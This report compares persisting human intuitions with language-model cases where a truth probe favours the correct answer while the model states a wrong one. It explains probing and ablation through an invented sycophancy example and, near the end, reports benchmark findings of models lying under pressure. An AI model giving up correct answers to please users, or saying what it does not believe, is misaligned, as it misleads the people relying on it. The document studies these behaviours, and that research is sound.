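# When a language model's internal truth representations and its stated answers disagree: are these cases like intuitions that persist after rejection?

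## Background: seemings, judgements, and how a probe reads a model

The Müller-Lyer illusion, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer devised in 1889, is a figure of two line segments that have the same length but look unequal. One segment has short fins at each end that fold back over it, like arrowheads. The other has fins that spread away from it, and most people see this one as longer. Someone who has measured both segments and is confident they are equal still sees one as longer.

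Thoughts can behave in the same way. Take the principle that every condition defines a set. Being a teacup is a condition, so there is a set of all teacups; being prime is a condition, so there is a set of all primes. Logicians call the general claim naive comprehension. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell’s Paradox* explains, even a contradictory condition causes no trouble, because it simply picks out the empty set. Trouble comes from a condition that looks harmless: *x is not a member of itself*. If every condition defines a set, this one defines a set R, and for every x

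x ∈ R if and only if x ∉ x.

That holds for every x, so it holds for R:

R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R.

R is a member of itself if and only if it is not, which is a contradiction. So no such set exists, and the principle that implies it does is false. Bertrand Russell found this argument around 1901 and sent it to the logician Gottlob Frege in June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's major work was in press. Frege's axioms implied the principle, so he hurriedly wrote an appendix about the contradiction.

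A reader can follow this argument, find no fault in it, give up the principle, and a minute later find it intuitive again that one can always collect the things that meet a condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) treats this as common. People who know which premise of a paradox is false often still find that premise intuitive, much as people who have measured the two lines still see them as unequal.

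A *seeming* is a state in which something strikes a subject as true, whether or not the subject believes it. The way the lines look is a perceptual seeming because it comes from the senses, and the apparent truth of naive comprehension is an intellectual seeming because it comes from thinking. A *persisting seeming* is one that remains after the subject has judged its content false.

Research on language models has found cases that may resemble intuitions that persist after a person rejects them. A simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity can sometimes recover the correct answer to a question when the model states a wrong one, for instance after a user has voiced a mistaken opinion. Assessing the comparison requires terms from both philosophy and engineering.

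### Seeming, belief, judgement and assertion

Suppose Mira looks at the Müller-Lyer figure for the first time. One line looks longer to her, which is a seeming. She measures both lines and concludes that they are equal, which is a judgement. While asleep that night, she still believes they are equal, though she isn't thinking about them. The next day she tells a friend that the lines are equal, which is an assertion. Later, to tease her small brother, she tells him that one is longer. This is also an assertion, but an insincere one, because it doesn't express her judgement.

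Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be the case. A person can believe something without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely has the thought in mind. He holds the belief *occurrently* when he is thinking it, and as a standing disposition the rest of the time.

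Judgement is an act, which Frege described as the step from merely entertaining a thought to acknowledging that it is true. He took assertion to be the outward sign of that step (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Assertion*). A person can utter a sentence without asserting it. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters "it is raining" but does not assert that it is raining. Similarly, a language model's output may or may not be an assertion, so this report uses the neutral term *stated answer* for what a model outputs in reply to a question.

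A person can have a seeming without the corresponding belief, as Mira does with the lines. It is just as ordinary to have a belief without the seeming. Most people believe that they were born on a certain date, to take an example in *Moral Intuition*, but the date does not strike them as true in the way that a square's having four sides does. The philosopher George Bealer, in a passage that Hunt quotes, notes that he believes many theorems because he has seen the proofs, though they seem to him neither true nor false. Seemings also come and go in a way that standing beliefs do not. Naive comprehension may strike a person as true when she considers it, but not while she is driving home.

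A person's judgement can also differ from their standing belief. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses a person who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often behaves as if they were not. On his account, the person clearly judges that they are equal but is somewhere between believing it and not believing it. Philosophers disagree about whether seemings are a kind of belief, an inclination towards one, or neither, but the examples above don't depend on which view is right.

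### What happens inside a transformer

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large system of numerical weights that training adjusts step by step. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the two stages that produce a chatbot. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a model that completes text well but is of little use in conversation. Posttraining then teaches the model the format of a dialogue and uses human rankings of replies to make the model more likely to give answers that people prefer.

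Nearly all current models are *transformers*. A transformer first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In one Llama model, "Colosseum" takes four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector at one layer and one token position is usually called an *activation*. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

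Layers revise by adding. Every layer takes the running vector at a position, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum, which in simplified notation is

hₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ),

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, hₖ the stream after layer k, and a and m the contributions of the two parts of each layer. The a terms come from attention and the m terms from a small network, the multilayer perceptron, that transforms each position on its own. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask what any single part put into it.

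Attention moves information between token positions. Each layer has many *attention heads* working in parallel, and each head computes, for the current token, a weighted mixture of information from that token and earlier ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". Information never moves from later tokens to earlier ones, so only the last position has access to the entire prompt. Researchers who want to study a model's state just before it answers therefore often record its activations at that position.

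After the final layer, a step called *unembedding* turns the last vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If only two answers A and B are in play, and A's logit leads B's by d, then

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A lead of zero means even odds, and a lead of 2 gives A a probability of about 88 per cent. The system picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one.

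### Probes and truth directions

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher feeds the model many statements whose truth value is known, records the activation h for each, and fits a rule that separates the true from the false. A linear probe uses the rule

score = w · h + b.

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". Researchers then test whether the rule correctly sorts statements that were not used to fit it.

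One can find w by minimising the number or size of errors on the training statements. A cruder recipe needs no search at all. Average the activations over the true statements to get μ⁺, average them over the false ones to get μ⁻, and subtract:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with b = −½ w · (μ⁺ + μ⁻).

This w points from the centre of the false statements to the centre of the true ones, and b is chosen so that the score is positive exactly when h is nearer to the true centre. It is the *mean-difference* version of a *truth direction*, a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements tend to separate. A fitted probe can instead give weight to any quirk that happens to separate the training examples. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes some probes that decode a quantity well along a direction the network does not use, and traces them to unregularised fitting, which puts no penalty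 on large weights.

A high success rate shows that the property is *decodable*, meaning that the activations contain enough information for a simple rule to recover it. Barez and colleagues list several ways in which this can mislead. The probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property. A complex enough probe may also be fitting noise. The standard check for this is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. Most importantly, an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will still find it.

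Millière and Buckner fit this into a wider debate about when an internal state represents something. On the theories they survey, the state must carry information about its object, and that information must also guide what the system goes on to do. A probe can provide evidence that the information is present, but testing whether the system uses it requires an intervention. The two kinds of test can give different results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in an image model that counts objects, a probe could decode some activations that the output did not depend on and could barely decode others that it did. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied truth probes on a language model in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) and found only a small overlap between the features that weighed most in the probe and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

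### Three other instruments

The *logit lens* applies the unembedding step, which normally runs only after the last layer, to earlier layers. In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the output at layer k is softmax(norm(hₖ) · U), where norm is a rescaling and U is the model's own unembedding matrix. The result is the answer the model would give if no later layer added anything. It can show, for example, the correct answer leading at layer 18 and a different one at layer 30. But a token that leads midway may have no influence on the final output, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a leading token. Early layers are hard to read this way because their vectors need not yet be in a form that U can translate. The tuned lens, a refinement described in *What do your logits know?* (2026), learns a correction for each layer and gives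 better-calibrated readings.

*Activation patching* changes a model's activations, whereas the lens only reads them. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the transplanted activation was enough to cause the change in that setting. If the answer stays the same, the relevant information was somewhere else, and the researcher tries another layer or position. Successfully patching a whole vector does not show which of its thousands of numbers caused the change.

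*Ablation* removes or neutralises something and checks what happens to the output. To ablate a probe's direction, one subtracts from h the part that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w,

where ‖w‖² is w · w. Afterwards w · h′ = 0 for every input, so the score no longer varies from one question to the next. Another version sets the component to its average value in place of zero. When the model's answers get worse, the removed information was contributing to them, provided the operation did not damage anything else along the way. When they stay the same, less follows than one might hope, because the model may hold the same information in a second place.

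### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers and a model far smaller than any real one. The model's residual stream holds three numbers at each position. The question is *Which city is the capital of Australia? (A) Canberra, (B) Sydney.* The correct option is A.

A researcher has built a mean-difference probe for this format. She ran the model on many two-option questions, none containing a user's opinion, and recorded the activation at the last token in a middle layer. She then sorted the activations by which option was correct, so that "A is correct" and "B is correct" take the places of "true" and "false". The averages came out as (3, 1, 0) for the A questions and (1, 2, 0) for the B questions. Subtracting gives w = (2, −1, 0), and the formula for b gives −2.5. For an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃), then,

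score = 2h₁ − h₂ − 2.5,

with a positive score favouring A. The third number has no weight in the probe because its average was the same in both groups.

She first asks the question without suggesting an answer. The activation is (2.9, 1.1, 0), the score is 5.8 − 1.1 − 2.5 = 2.2, and the model gives A a probability of 90 per cent and answers "A". She then asks again, adding one sentence: "I believe the answer is B." The activation is now (2.6, 1.3, −3). The score falls to 5.2 − 1.3 − 2.5 = 1.4, still well on the side of A, but the probability of A falls to 17 per cent and the model answers "B".

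This is a *dissociation*, in which a measure of the model's internal state favours one answer but the model states another. The change of answer is also a small case of *sycophancy*, which here means giving up a correct answer to agree with a user's mistaken opinion or doubt.

At least two mechanisms could produce the readings so far. In the first, the later layers add the probe's score to the third number, which tracks the option the user has backed, and the sum is A's lead over B. When the model is asked plainly, A's lead is 2.2 + 0, which gives A a probability of 90 per cent. After the user's remark, the lead is 1.4 − 3 = −1.6, and the probability is 17 per cent. Under this mechanism, the model uses the information about the correct answer, but the user's opinion outweighs it. In the second, later attention heads take all their input from earlier tokens and don't use the three numbers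 at this position, so the probe's score has no effect on the answer. To tell the two mechanisms apart, the researcher sets the component along w to its average, which makes the score zero, and asks the plain question again.

| Run | Probe score | Probability of A if later layers use the score | Probability of A if later layers bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 2.2 | 90% | 90% |
| With "I believe the answer is B" | 1.4 | 17% | 17% |
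| Plain question, component ablated | 0 | 50% | 90% |

Only the last row distinguishes them. Patching adds evidence that something in the network uses the score. If the researcher copies only the third number from the plain run into the run with the user's opinion, replacing −3 with 0, A's lead becomes 1.4 and its probability 80 per cent. The model answers "A" again, so the number that tracks the user's view caused the switch. Real models have thousands of unlabelled numbers per position, so separating one influence from another is much harder.

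In both Mira and the invented model, something continues to favour one answer even though the considered or stated answer is different. The lines still look unequal to Mira after she has measured them, and the probe's score still favours Canberra after the model has answered Sydney. The persisting answer is wrong in Mira's case and correct in the model's, but this need not undermine the comparison, since a seeming can be true or false. It is harder to say whether the probe has detected anything that deserves to be called a seeming, and whether a model that answers Sydney has thereby judged Canberra to be wrong.

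## Intuitions that persist after rejection: what the human case involves

Persisting seemings are the main evidence in a dispute about what an intuition is. David Lewis held that our intuitions are simply opinions. If he was right, nobody can have the intuition that p without believing that p. George Bealer replies that he has such an intuition himself. Naive comprehension still seems true to him, though he no longer believes it, because he knows the paradoxes. Step by step:

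1. If an intuition that p is a belief that p, then anyone who has the intuition that p believes that p.
2. Bealer has the intuition that naive comprehension is true.
3. He does not believe that it is true.
4. So an intuition is not a belief.

Bealer's second example is the principle that a sentence "P" is true exactly when P. It works well for "Snow is white", which is true exactly when snow is white. But when applied to "This sentence is not true", it implies that the sentence is true exactly when it is not. Bealer therefore rejects the principle, but it still seems true to him. He concludes that an intuition is a state of its own kind, an intellectual seeming. Nimtz (2010) observes that many philosophers suspect this argument defeats the view that intuitions are beliefs. Most of the dispute is about step 3.

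### The reply that the belief survives

A person who learns that a principle is false gains the belief that it is false, but she does not necessarily lose her old belief that it is true. Koksvik (2011), in *Intuition, Belief and Rational Criticisability*, gives this reply to Bealer on behalf of a view he goes on to attack. On this reply, Bealer believes both naive comprehension and its negation, and he is wrong when he says otherwise. He could easily make this mistake, because people readily confuse believing that p is false with not believing p. Sensible people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. The version of Bealer's argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works only if the person's beliefs are not contradictory, which this reply denies.

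In *Intuitions Might Not Be Sui Generis*, Hunt argues for a similar position on different grounds. He reads Bealer as relying on the claim that beliefs give way to strong contrary evidence and intuitions don't. Hunt doubts both halves of this claim. Prejudices, committed smokers' rosy beliefs about smoking, and the belief that the world is just all resist evidence, so an intuition that persists despite contrary evidence may simply be a belief of this kind. Many intuitions also fade. Someone who becomes a thoroughgoing utilitarian may lose both the belief and the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

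Bealer also holds that intimidation or brainwashing can make a person believe almost anything, at least briefly, but cannot do the same to intuitions. Hunt answers that much milder methods already shift the intuitions people report. Experimenters have done this by changing the order or wording of the cases they present. Bealer falls back on the claim that intuitions are on the whole more resistant than beliefs. Hunt points out that an average difference would not help anyone decide whether a particular state is an unusually pliable intuition or an unusually stubborn belief.

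The fact that some intuitions fade does little to weaken the four steps above, because one intuition without belief is enough to refute the claim that every intuition is a belief. Hunt replies that a feature of a few intuitions, perhaps only the mathematical ones, can't distinguish intuitions as a kind. This is a fair objection to Bealer's general theory, but it matters less for persisting seemings, which by definition don't fade. The point about stubborn beliefs is harder to answer, because a stubborn belief would look more like a persisting seeming than like any other intuition.

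### Koksvik on rational criticism

Koksvik wants an argument that doesn't depend on Bealer's report about himself. His example is a principle related to naive comprehension: if all Fs are Gs and all Gs are Fs, then the set of the Fs is the set of the Gs. Nearly everyone finds this obvious, but it leads to a contradiction when F and G are both "thing that is not a member of itself". The principle then implies that the set of such things is identical to itself, so there is such a set, and Russell's contradiction follows.

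Suppose Mira, who measured the two lines earlier, learns this proof. She now believes that the principle is false, and it still strikes her as true. Koksvik argues, in slightly simplified form:

1. Anyone who believes both a proposition and its negation is open to rational criticism for it, unless special circumstances shield her.
2. Some people have the intuition that the principle is true and believe that it is false.
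3. None of them is open to rational criticism for that combination.
4. Some of them are in no special circumstances.
5. So some people who have the intuition do not believe the principle.

The special circumstances are cases in which a contradiction is hard to spot, or in which a person keeps the two beliefs separate and never considers them together. Neither applies to Mira, because the principle still seems true to her even when she has both it and its disproof in mind.

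Koksvik argues that Mira's being unable to help herself doesn't explain why she escapes criticism. His example is a father who knows that his child has died and cannot stop believing that the child is alive. We may sympathize with the father, but his beliefs conflict and he ought not to hold both, whereas nobody thinks that the lines ought to stop looking unequal.

Another objection is that a false intuition might be a rational failing in its own right. Koksvik thinks this is wrong, but says it wouldn't undermine his view if it were true. A hiker who ignores a local's advice while wearing a bowler hat can be criticized for ignoring the advice, but not for doing so in a bowler hat. Likewise, even if Mira were at fault for having the intuition, she wouldn't necessarily be at fault for having it alongside her belief.

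The same reasoning counts against the idea that a seeming is a degree of confidence. A stick half in water looks bent, but someone who knows about refraction might be 95 per cent sure that it is straight. If its looking bent were a degree of confidence that it is bent, that confidence could be at most 5 per cent without making her incoherent, yet the stick looks plainly bent. Running a hand down the stick makes her surer that it is straight, but it looks just as bent as before. Koksvik concludes that intuitions, like perceptions, are experiences. An experience can be misleading, but it can't contradict a belief the way another belief can.

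Hunt would probably dispute premise 1. He allows that a person may weigh the evidence properly and do everything else she ought to do as a thinker, yet still keep her belief. If she is blameless, holding contradictory beliefs doesn't always call for criticism, and Mira might hold such beliefs. But this would make the father's case and Mira's alike, and they don't seem alike, because only the father's thinking has gone wrong. Koksvik accepts that this verdict is an intuition, but it is about rationality, so relying on it doesn't require assuming anything about what intuitions are. Koksvik's argument is a good reason to deny that persisting seemings are beliefs.

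### Inclinations to believe

Koksvik sets aside one important family of views, on which an intuition is a disposition, or inclination, to believe. A person on a diet can be inclined to take a second slice of cake and not take it, without contradiction. In the same way, Mira might be inclined to believe the principle but, because she knows the proof, not believe it.

Nimtz builds this into a disjunctive account, on which having an intuition that p is either believing that p or being inclined to believe it. Ordinary intuitions are beliefs, while in Bealer's examples a person is inclined to believe that p but believes that not-p. The account keeps what is plausible in Bealer's step 3 without requiring a new kind of mental state.

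Elijah Chudnoff, however, holds that someone can have an intuition without any inclination to judge that it is true. He compares this to perception. The inside of a hollow mask looks like a face pointing outwards. People who know about the illusion aren't tempted to think that the face points outwards, but it still looks that way to them.

Kelsall, in *Is intuition best treated as a sui generis mental state*, defends the inclination view by explaining how Chudnoff could be wrong about his own inclinations. On Kelsall's account, unconscious reasoning takes a person's background beliefs and theories as input and produces an inclination to believe. Conscious reasoning can then reject the result. Someone who has rejected p may think that the inclination has gone when the unconscious process is still producing it. Chudnoff finds it implausible that a person would overlook a conscious inclination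 of his own, but Koksvik, who opposes the belief view, does not.

Kelsall also questions the comparison with perception. No amount of knowledge makes the mask look hollow, but intuitions often change with what a person learns. Most three-year-olds find it intuitive that all beliefs are true, but older children do not. Kelsall himself once found it intuitive that knowledge is justified true belief, and lost the intuition after reading Edmund Gettier's 1963 counterexamples. He recognises that Bealer and Chudnoff could compare these cases to a glance rather than an illusion: a shape outside the window looks like a bird until one looks properly and sees a balloon. That would save the comparison for intuitions that fade, but it would not explain why some fade and others persist.

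### Boghossian, Williamson and the parrot

Philosophers have recently debated whether the Müller-Lyer illusion can settle whether a seeming is a belief or a disposition to believe. Paul Boghossian argued in 2021 that a seeming presents a proposition as true and is neither of these. It usually produces an inclination to believe the proposition, but knowledge can block this. He says that someone who has known the illusion for years may lose all inclination to believe that the lines differ in length, even though one still looks longer.

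In *Boghossian, Müller-Lyer, the Parrot, and the Nazi*, Williamson replies that the illusion refutes the claim that whenever something appears to be so, the subject believes it, but not the weaker claim that the subject is at least disposed to believe it. The visual system may still produce this disposition in a viewer who knows better, and she may still have it even as she inhibits it. To refute the weaker claim, Boghossian needs evidence that the appearance persists after the disposition is gone. Williamson finds none, and cites experiments in which various cues, and possibly habituation, weakened the appearance itself, in some cases almost to nothing.

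Boghossian also appeals to animals. Pigeons, parrots and even insects are subject to the illusion, and he thinks we should hesitate to credit them with dispositions to believe. One study he cites tested Alex, a grey parrot with more than 90 vocalisations. Shown two lines of different colours and asked "What color bigger?", Alex named the right colour about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers describe him as making judgements, and Williamson thinks it would be perverse to deny him beliefs. Flies are a harder case, but the scientist who studied them says only that they behave as though they experience the illusion. In general, the evidence that an animal undergoes the illusion is that it acts as it would if it believed one line was longer, so this evidence can hardly show that the line looks longer to the animal without the animal being disposed to believe that it is.

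Boghossian's example of an intellectual seeming that persists is the principle that when two things look exactly alike, either both look red or neither does. A long row of colour patches can run from red to orange with each patch impossible to tell from the next. If the principle were true, the orange patch at the end would look red, because the first patch does. It doesn't, so the principle is false, but it still seems true.

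Williamson points out that "look exactly alike" is ambiguous. If it means that the two patches have the same look, the principle is true, and the row shows only that looks can differ without our noticing. If it means that the patches look as if they are the same, the principle is false. So the claim that still seems true is not the one we have rejected. In a genuine case of a persisting seeming, the subject must have rejected the same content that still seems true.

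Replacing "look exactly alike" with "are visually indiscriminable" removes the ambiguity. Williamson knows that this version is false but admits that it still has some appeal for him. The appeal consists in a slight temptation to assent, which he is in no danger of giving in to. He suggests that the temptation comes from a built-in rule of thumb that is efficient but not perfectly reliable.

### Seeming as presentation

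Chudnoff and Boghossian think this leaves something out. On Chudnoff's account, intuition presents abstract matters as being a certain way, just as perception does with the surrounding world. John Bengson holds that perceptual experiences and intuitions are, at a suitable level of abstraction, the same type of state, which he calls a presentation. He distinguishes presentations from beliefs, hunches, inclinations and what he calls seemings, a word he uses more narrowly than this report does. A presentation can explain why someone is tempted to assent, but it is distinct from the temptation, and on Chudnoff's view it can remain after the temptation has gone.

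The view is easier to accept for the lines than for the principle about sets. A viewer who felt no temptation to think that the lines differ would still have a visual experience to describe. It is much less clear what would remain for someone who felt no temptation to accept the principle. Chudnoff and Boghossian report something beyond the temptation, but Williamson looks for it in his own case and finds only the temptation. Neither side can check the other's report, so the question is open for intellectual seemings.

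### Experiments on rejected ideas

Psychologists can measure whether a rejected idea still interferes with what a person does, which is easier than asking how it feels. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, gave 65 undergraduates 200 short statements and asked them to judge each as true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. The statements covered five concepts in each of ten fields, from astronomy to fractions. For each concept there were four statements of similar form:

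| Statement | On the intuitive theory | On the scientific theory |
|---|---|---|
| The moon revolves around the Earth | True | True |
| The sun revolves around the moon | False | False |
| The sun revolves around the Earth | True | False |
| The Earth revolves around the sun | False | True |

The students found the last two statements harder than the first two, which should not happen if learning the science erases the earlier theory. Averaged over the ten fields, their accuracy was about 84 per cent when the two theories agreed and about 63 per cent when they conflicted. They were also slower on the conflicting statements, for example by 0.6 seconds for fractions and 0.4 seconds for matter.

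Many of the errors presumably came from students who had never given up the intuitive theory, since students were right about conflicting statements on evolution only 47 per cent of the time. Slower correct answers are better evidence of persistence after rejection, and Shtulman and Valcarcel found them in nine of the ten fields. They also report that the lag was larger for theories that students typically correct later in life. But their figures for the separate fields average about 0.38 seconds for theories corrected early and 0.30 for those corrected late, so this study doesn't show whether the old ideas weaken with time.

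The same two researchers repeated the experiment with 150 students in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012). Students took almost half a second longer on the conflicting statements, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. The effect appeared for 86 per cent of the 50 concepts. Students with the highest overall accuracy were especially slow on the conflicting statements. This counts against the explanation that students had learned the counterintuitive facts less well and so retrieved them slowly, because the students who knew the most science should then have shown the smallest lag.

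Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, tested whether decades of use would remove the lag. They compared 104 younger adults (average age about 20) with 48 older adults (average age 65). The lag on correct answers was 0.36 seconds for the younger group and 0.69 seconds for the older group, but the older adults were slower at everything, and their 2.11-second lag on fractions raised their average. The ten science professors among the older adults made fewer mistakes than the others but still had a lag of 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.82 seconds for the humanities professors and 0.72 seconds for the non-professors. The difference was not statistically significant, but a group of ten is too small to show that expertise makes no difference.

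Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, give the best answer to the sceptic because they tried to remove the conflict by teaching. They gave 138 students statements about life and matter, such as "bacteria need nutrients", before and after a seven-minute tutorial that named and corrected the common misconception about one of the two subjects. Accuracy on counterintuitive statements in the taught subject rose from 81 to 92 per cent. The extra time students took on these statements, compared with intuitive ones, fell from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it fell just as much in the untaught subject, so practice rather than teaching explains the change. In a separate experiment with 100 students, showing scientific diagrams between the statements also raised accuracy but did not speed up the answers. Students who had just been told the right answer, and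 nearly always gave it, were still slower to give it when it went against intuition.

The old ideas can also determine people's answers. Shtulman and Harrington describe earlier work in which professional physicists, answering under time pressure, accepted explanations such as "moss forms around rocks in order to stop soil erosion". People with Alzheimer's disease accept such explanations even without time pressure, while healthy people of the same age mostly don't. The natural interpretation is that healthy adults hold the old ideas back, and that people fail to do this when they have too little time or when the disease has damaged their ability to do it.

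The effect also occurs outside science. In three experiments reported in *Core intuitions about persons co-exist and interfere with acquired Christian beliefs*, Barlev (2015) gave religious believers a similar task, using statements about God on which their doctrine and their ordinary intuitions about persons disagreed.

These experiments support the claim that rejected ideas persist and continue to compete for assent, but they don't show what kind of state persists. A contradictory belief, an inclination or a presentation would each slow an answer down. Shtulman and Harrington themselves sometimes describe the conflict as one between beliefs. A delay of a tenth of a second is evidence of a pull towards the wrong answer, but only the student's own report can show whether that answer seemed true to her.

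### Five conditions

The clear human cases, such as Mira and the principle about sets, have five features that can serve as a test of the cases in language models:

1. The subject is in a state that represents some content as true.
2. The subject has judged that same content to be false.
3. The state survives the judgement.
4. The state still pulls the subject towards assenting to the content.
5. Being in the state, while judging its content false, is not itself a rational failing.

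Conditions 2 and 3 make a seeming a persisting one, so no theory of intuition can drop them. The theories differ over the rest. Anyone who thinks a persisting intuition is a contradictory belief has to drop condition 5, unless they agree with Hunt that some stubborn beliefs are blameless. On the inclination view of Nimtz, Kelsall and Williamson, condition 1 adds nothing to condition 4, because the content's seeming true just is the subject's feeling drawn to accept it. Chudnoff and Boghossian would drop condition 4, since they think the pull usually comes with a seeming but need not. Koksvik would drop it too, comparing an intuition to the fear of a spider that one knows to be harmless and arguing that the fear could remain after every disposition to act on it had gone. Some theorists, including Bealer and Boghossian, also require the state to be conscious.

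Setting aside any requirement of consciousness, a state that meets all five conditions is therefore a persisting seeming on both the inclination view and the presentation view. A state that represents a content as true without inclining the subject to believe it might still count for Chudnoff, but would not for Williamson. If the subject never judged the content false, the state is not a persisting seeming on anyone's view, however strongly it represents the content.

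## Four readings of a disagreement between probe and answer

In the invented example, after the user backed Sydney, the model answered "Sydney" even though the probe's score still favoured Canberra. A case like this has at least four readings, which differ on whether the internal state is a seeming, a belief or neither, and on whether the answer conflicts with it.

### Overridden seeming

On this reading, the model still represents Canberra as the capital when it answers, but something else determines the answer. Mira is in the same position with the two lines. She bases her answer on her measurement, but the figure looks the same to her as it did before.

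This is plausible because each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so a later layer can outweigh an earlier contribution without erasing it. The model may then answer "Sydney" while a probe still detects "Canberra". Training gives another reason to expect this. A model learns most of its geography in pretraining. Posttraining then rewards replies that people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. Adding a tendency to agree may change the network less than altering what it has learned about Australia.

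However, Mira's judgement overrides her seeming on the basis of evidence, whereas a habit of agreeing with users may be what overrides the model's signal. Such a habit could suppress the correct answer without the model judging it to be wrong. The signal would then survive, as the seeming does in the illusion, but it would not be a persisting seeming.

### Insincere assertion

If the model is like a liar, the internal state is its belief and the answer is a lie.

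Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave an early statement of this reading in their title, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They fed models 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and companies, and trained a small neural network to tell from the models' activations which sentences were true. They trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. With activations from the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71 per cent on OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent on Llama 2 7B. Azaria and Mitchell describe the network as extracting the model's "internal belief".

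Yet none of the three explanations they give for a model's false statements involves deceit. First, a model writes one token at a time and cannot take any back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it has few ways to finish truthfully, and the GPT-4 of March 2023 finished with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. Second, the truth may have many wordings. If six correct continuations have a probability of 12 per cent each and one false continuation has 20 per cent, the truth has 72 per cent in total, but the most probable continuation is false. Third, systems often pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so they sometimes produce an improbable falsehood.

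Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying more precisely as making a statement that differs from one's belief and intending the receiver to accept that statement as true. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to deceive. They first raise a matter in a situation where the truth would be awkward. Then, without that pressure, they ask the model a neutral question about the same matter three times, adding two indirect questions if the matter is yes-or-no. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief and do not count it as lying. Otherwise they compare its belief with what it said under pressure.

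They tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Among the ten in their main table, statements made under pressure contradicted the model's answers to the neutral questions in 27 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lowest share, and 63 per cent for Grok 2, the highest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to answer the neutral questions more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). This is hard to explain if the false statements come from ignorance, because models that know more should then make fewer of them. When the researchers followed up with a question that removed the pressure, GPT-4o's reports of whether it had lied agreed with the benchmark's labels in 84 per cent of cases.

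This is the best evidence for insincere assertion, but it does not show that the correct answer was active in the model while it gave the false one, because Ren and colleagues compare two stated answers from two contexts and use no probe to measure belief. They also build the intent to mislead into the situations without testing whether the model has it. A model's self-report is weaker evidence than a confession, because a model that rereads its earlier reply without the pressure may only be noticing a mistake, as an editor would.

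The benchmark's situations also differ from ordinary sycophancy. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds, including inventing statistics, continuing a draft that contains falsehoods and standing by an earlier false claim. None is simply a user voicing a mistaken opinion. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein offer a way to connect these situations with sycophancy. They suggest that answers that shift with the prompt might come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, combined with a gap between what the model believes and what it says.

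### No second verdict

A quiz contestant has heard of both Canberra and Sydney, has no idea which is Australia's capital, and guesses Sydney. A slightly stronger response to "Canberra" on a brain scan would not show that she secretly knew the answer. Similarly, a model's activations may contain some relevant information, and a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples may combine it into an answer that the model never computed.

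Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT, a small transformer that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, to explain how a probe could find information that the model doesn't use. Probes could read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But a powerful enough probe could, in principle, recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules during its own training, and work out the board itself. The researchers tested whether the model used the board information by editing its activations. Its predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, which showed that it did. A truth probe needs the same kind of test before its success shows that the model has drawn any conclusion.

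Some of Azaria and Mitchell's results support this reading. When they asked OPT-6.7b directly whether statements were true, it was right at most 52 per cent of the time, and giving it worked examples raised the average only to about 54. A model that answers at chance has no stated verdict for a probe to contradict. They also tested the classifier on 245 statements the model had written. It was right about 56 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, and it labelled roughly 70 per cent of the statements true when only 49 per cent were. Raising the threshold for "true" increased its accuracy to between 65 and 71 per cent. They suggest that the classifier may accept any sentence that sounds plausible. It gave "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" a 5 per cent chance of being true, probably because of the odd word.

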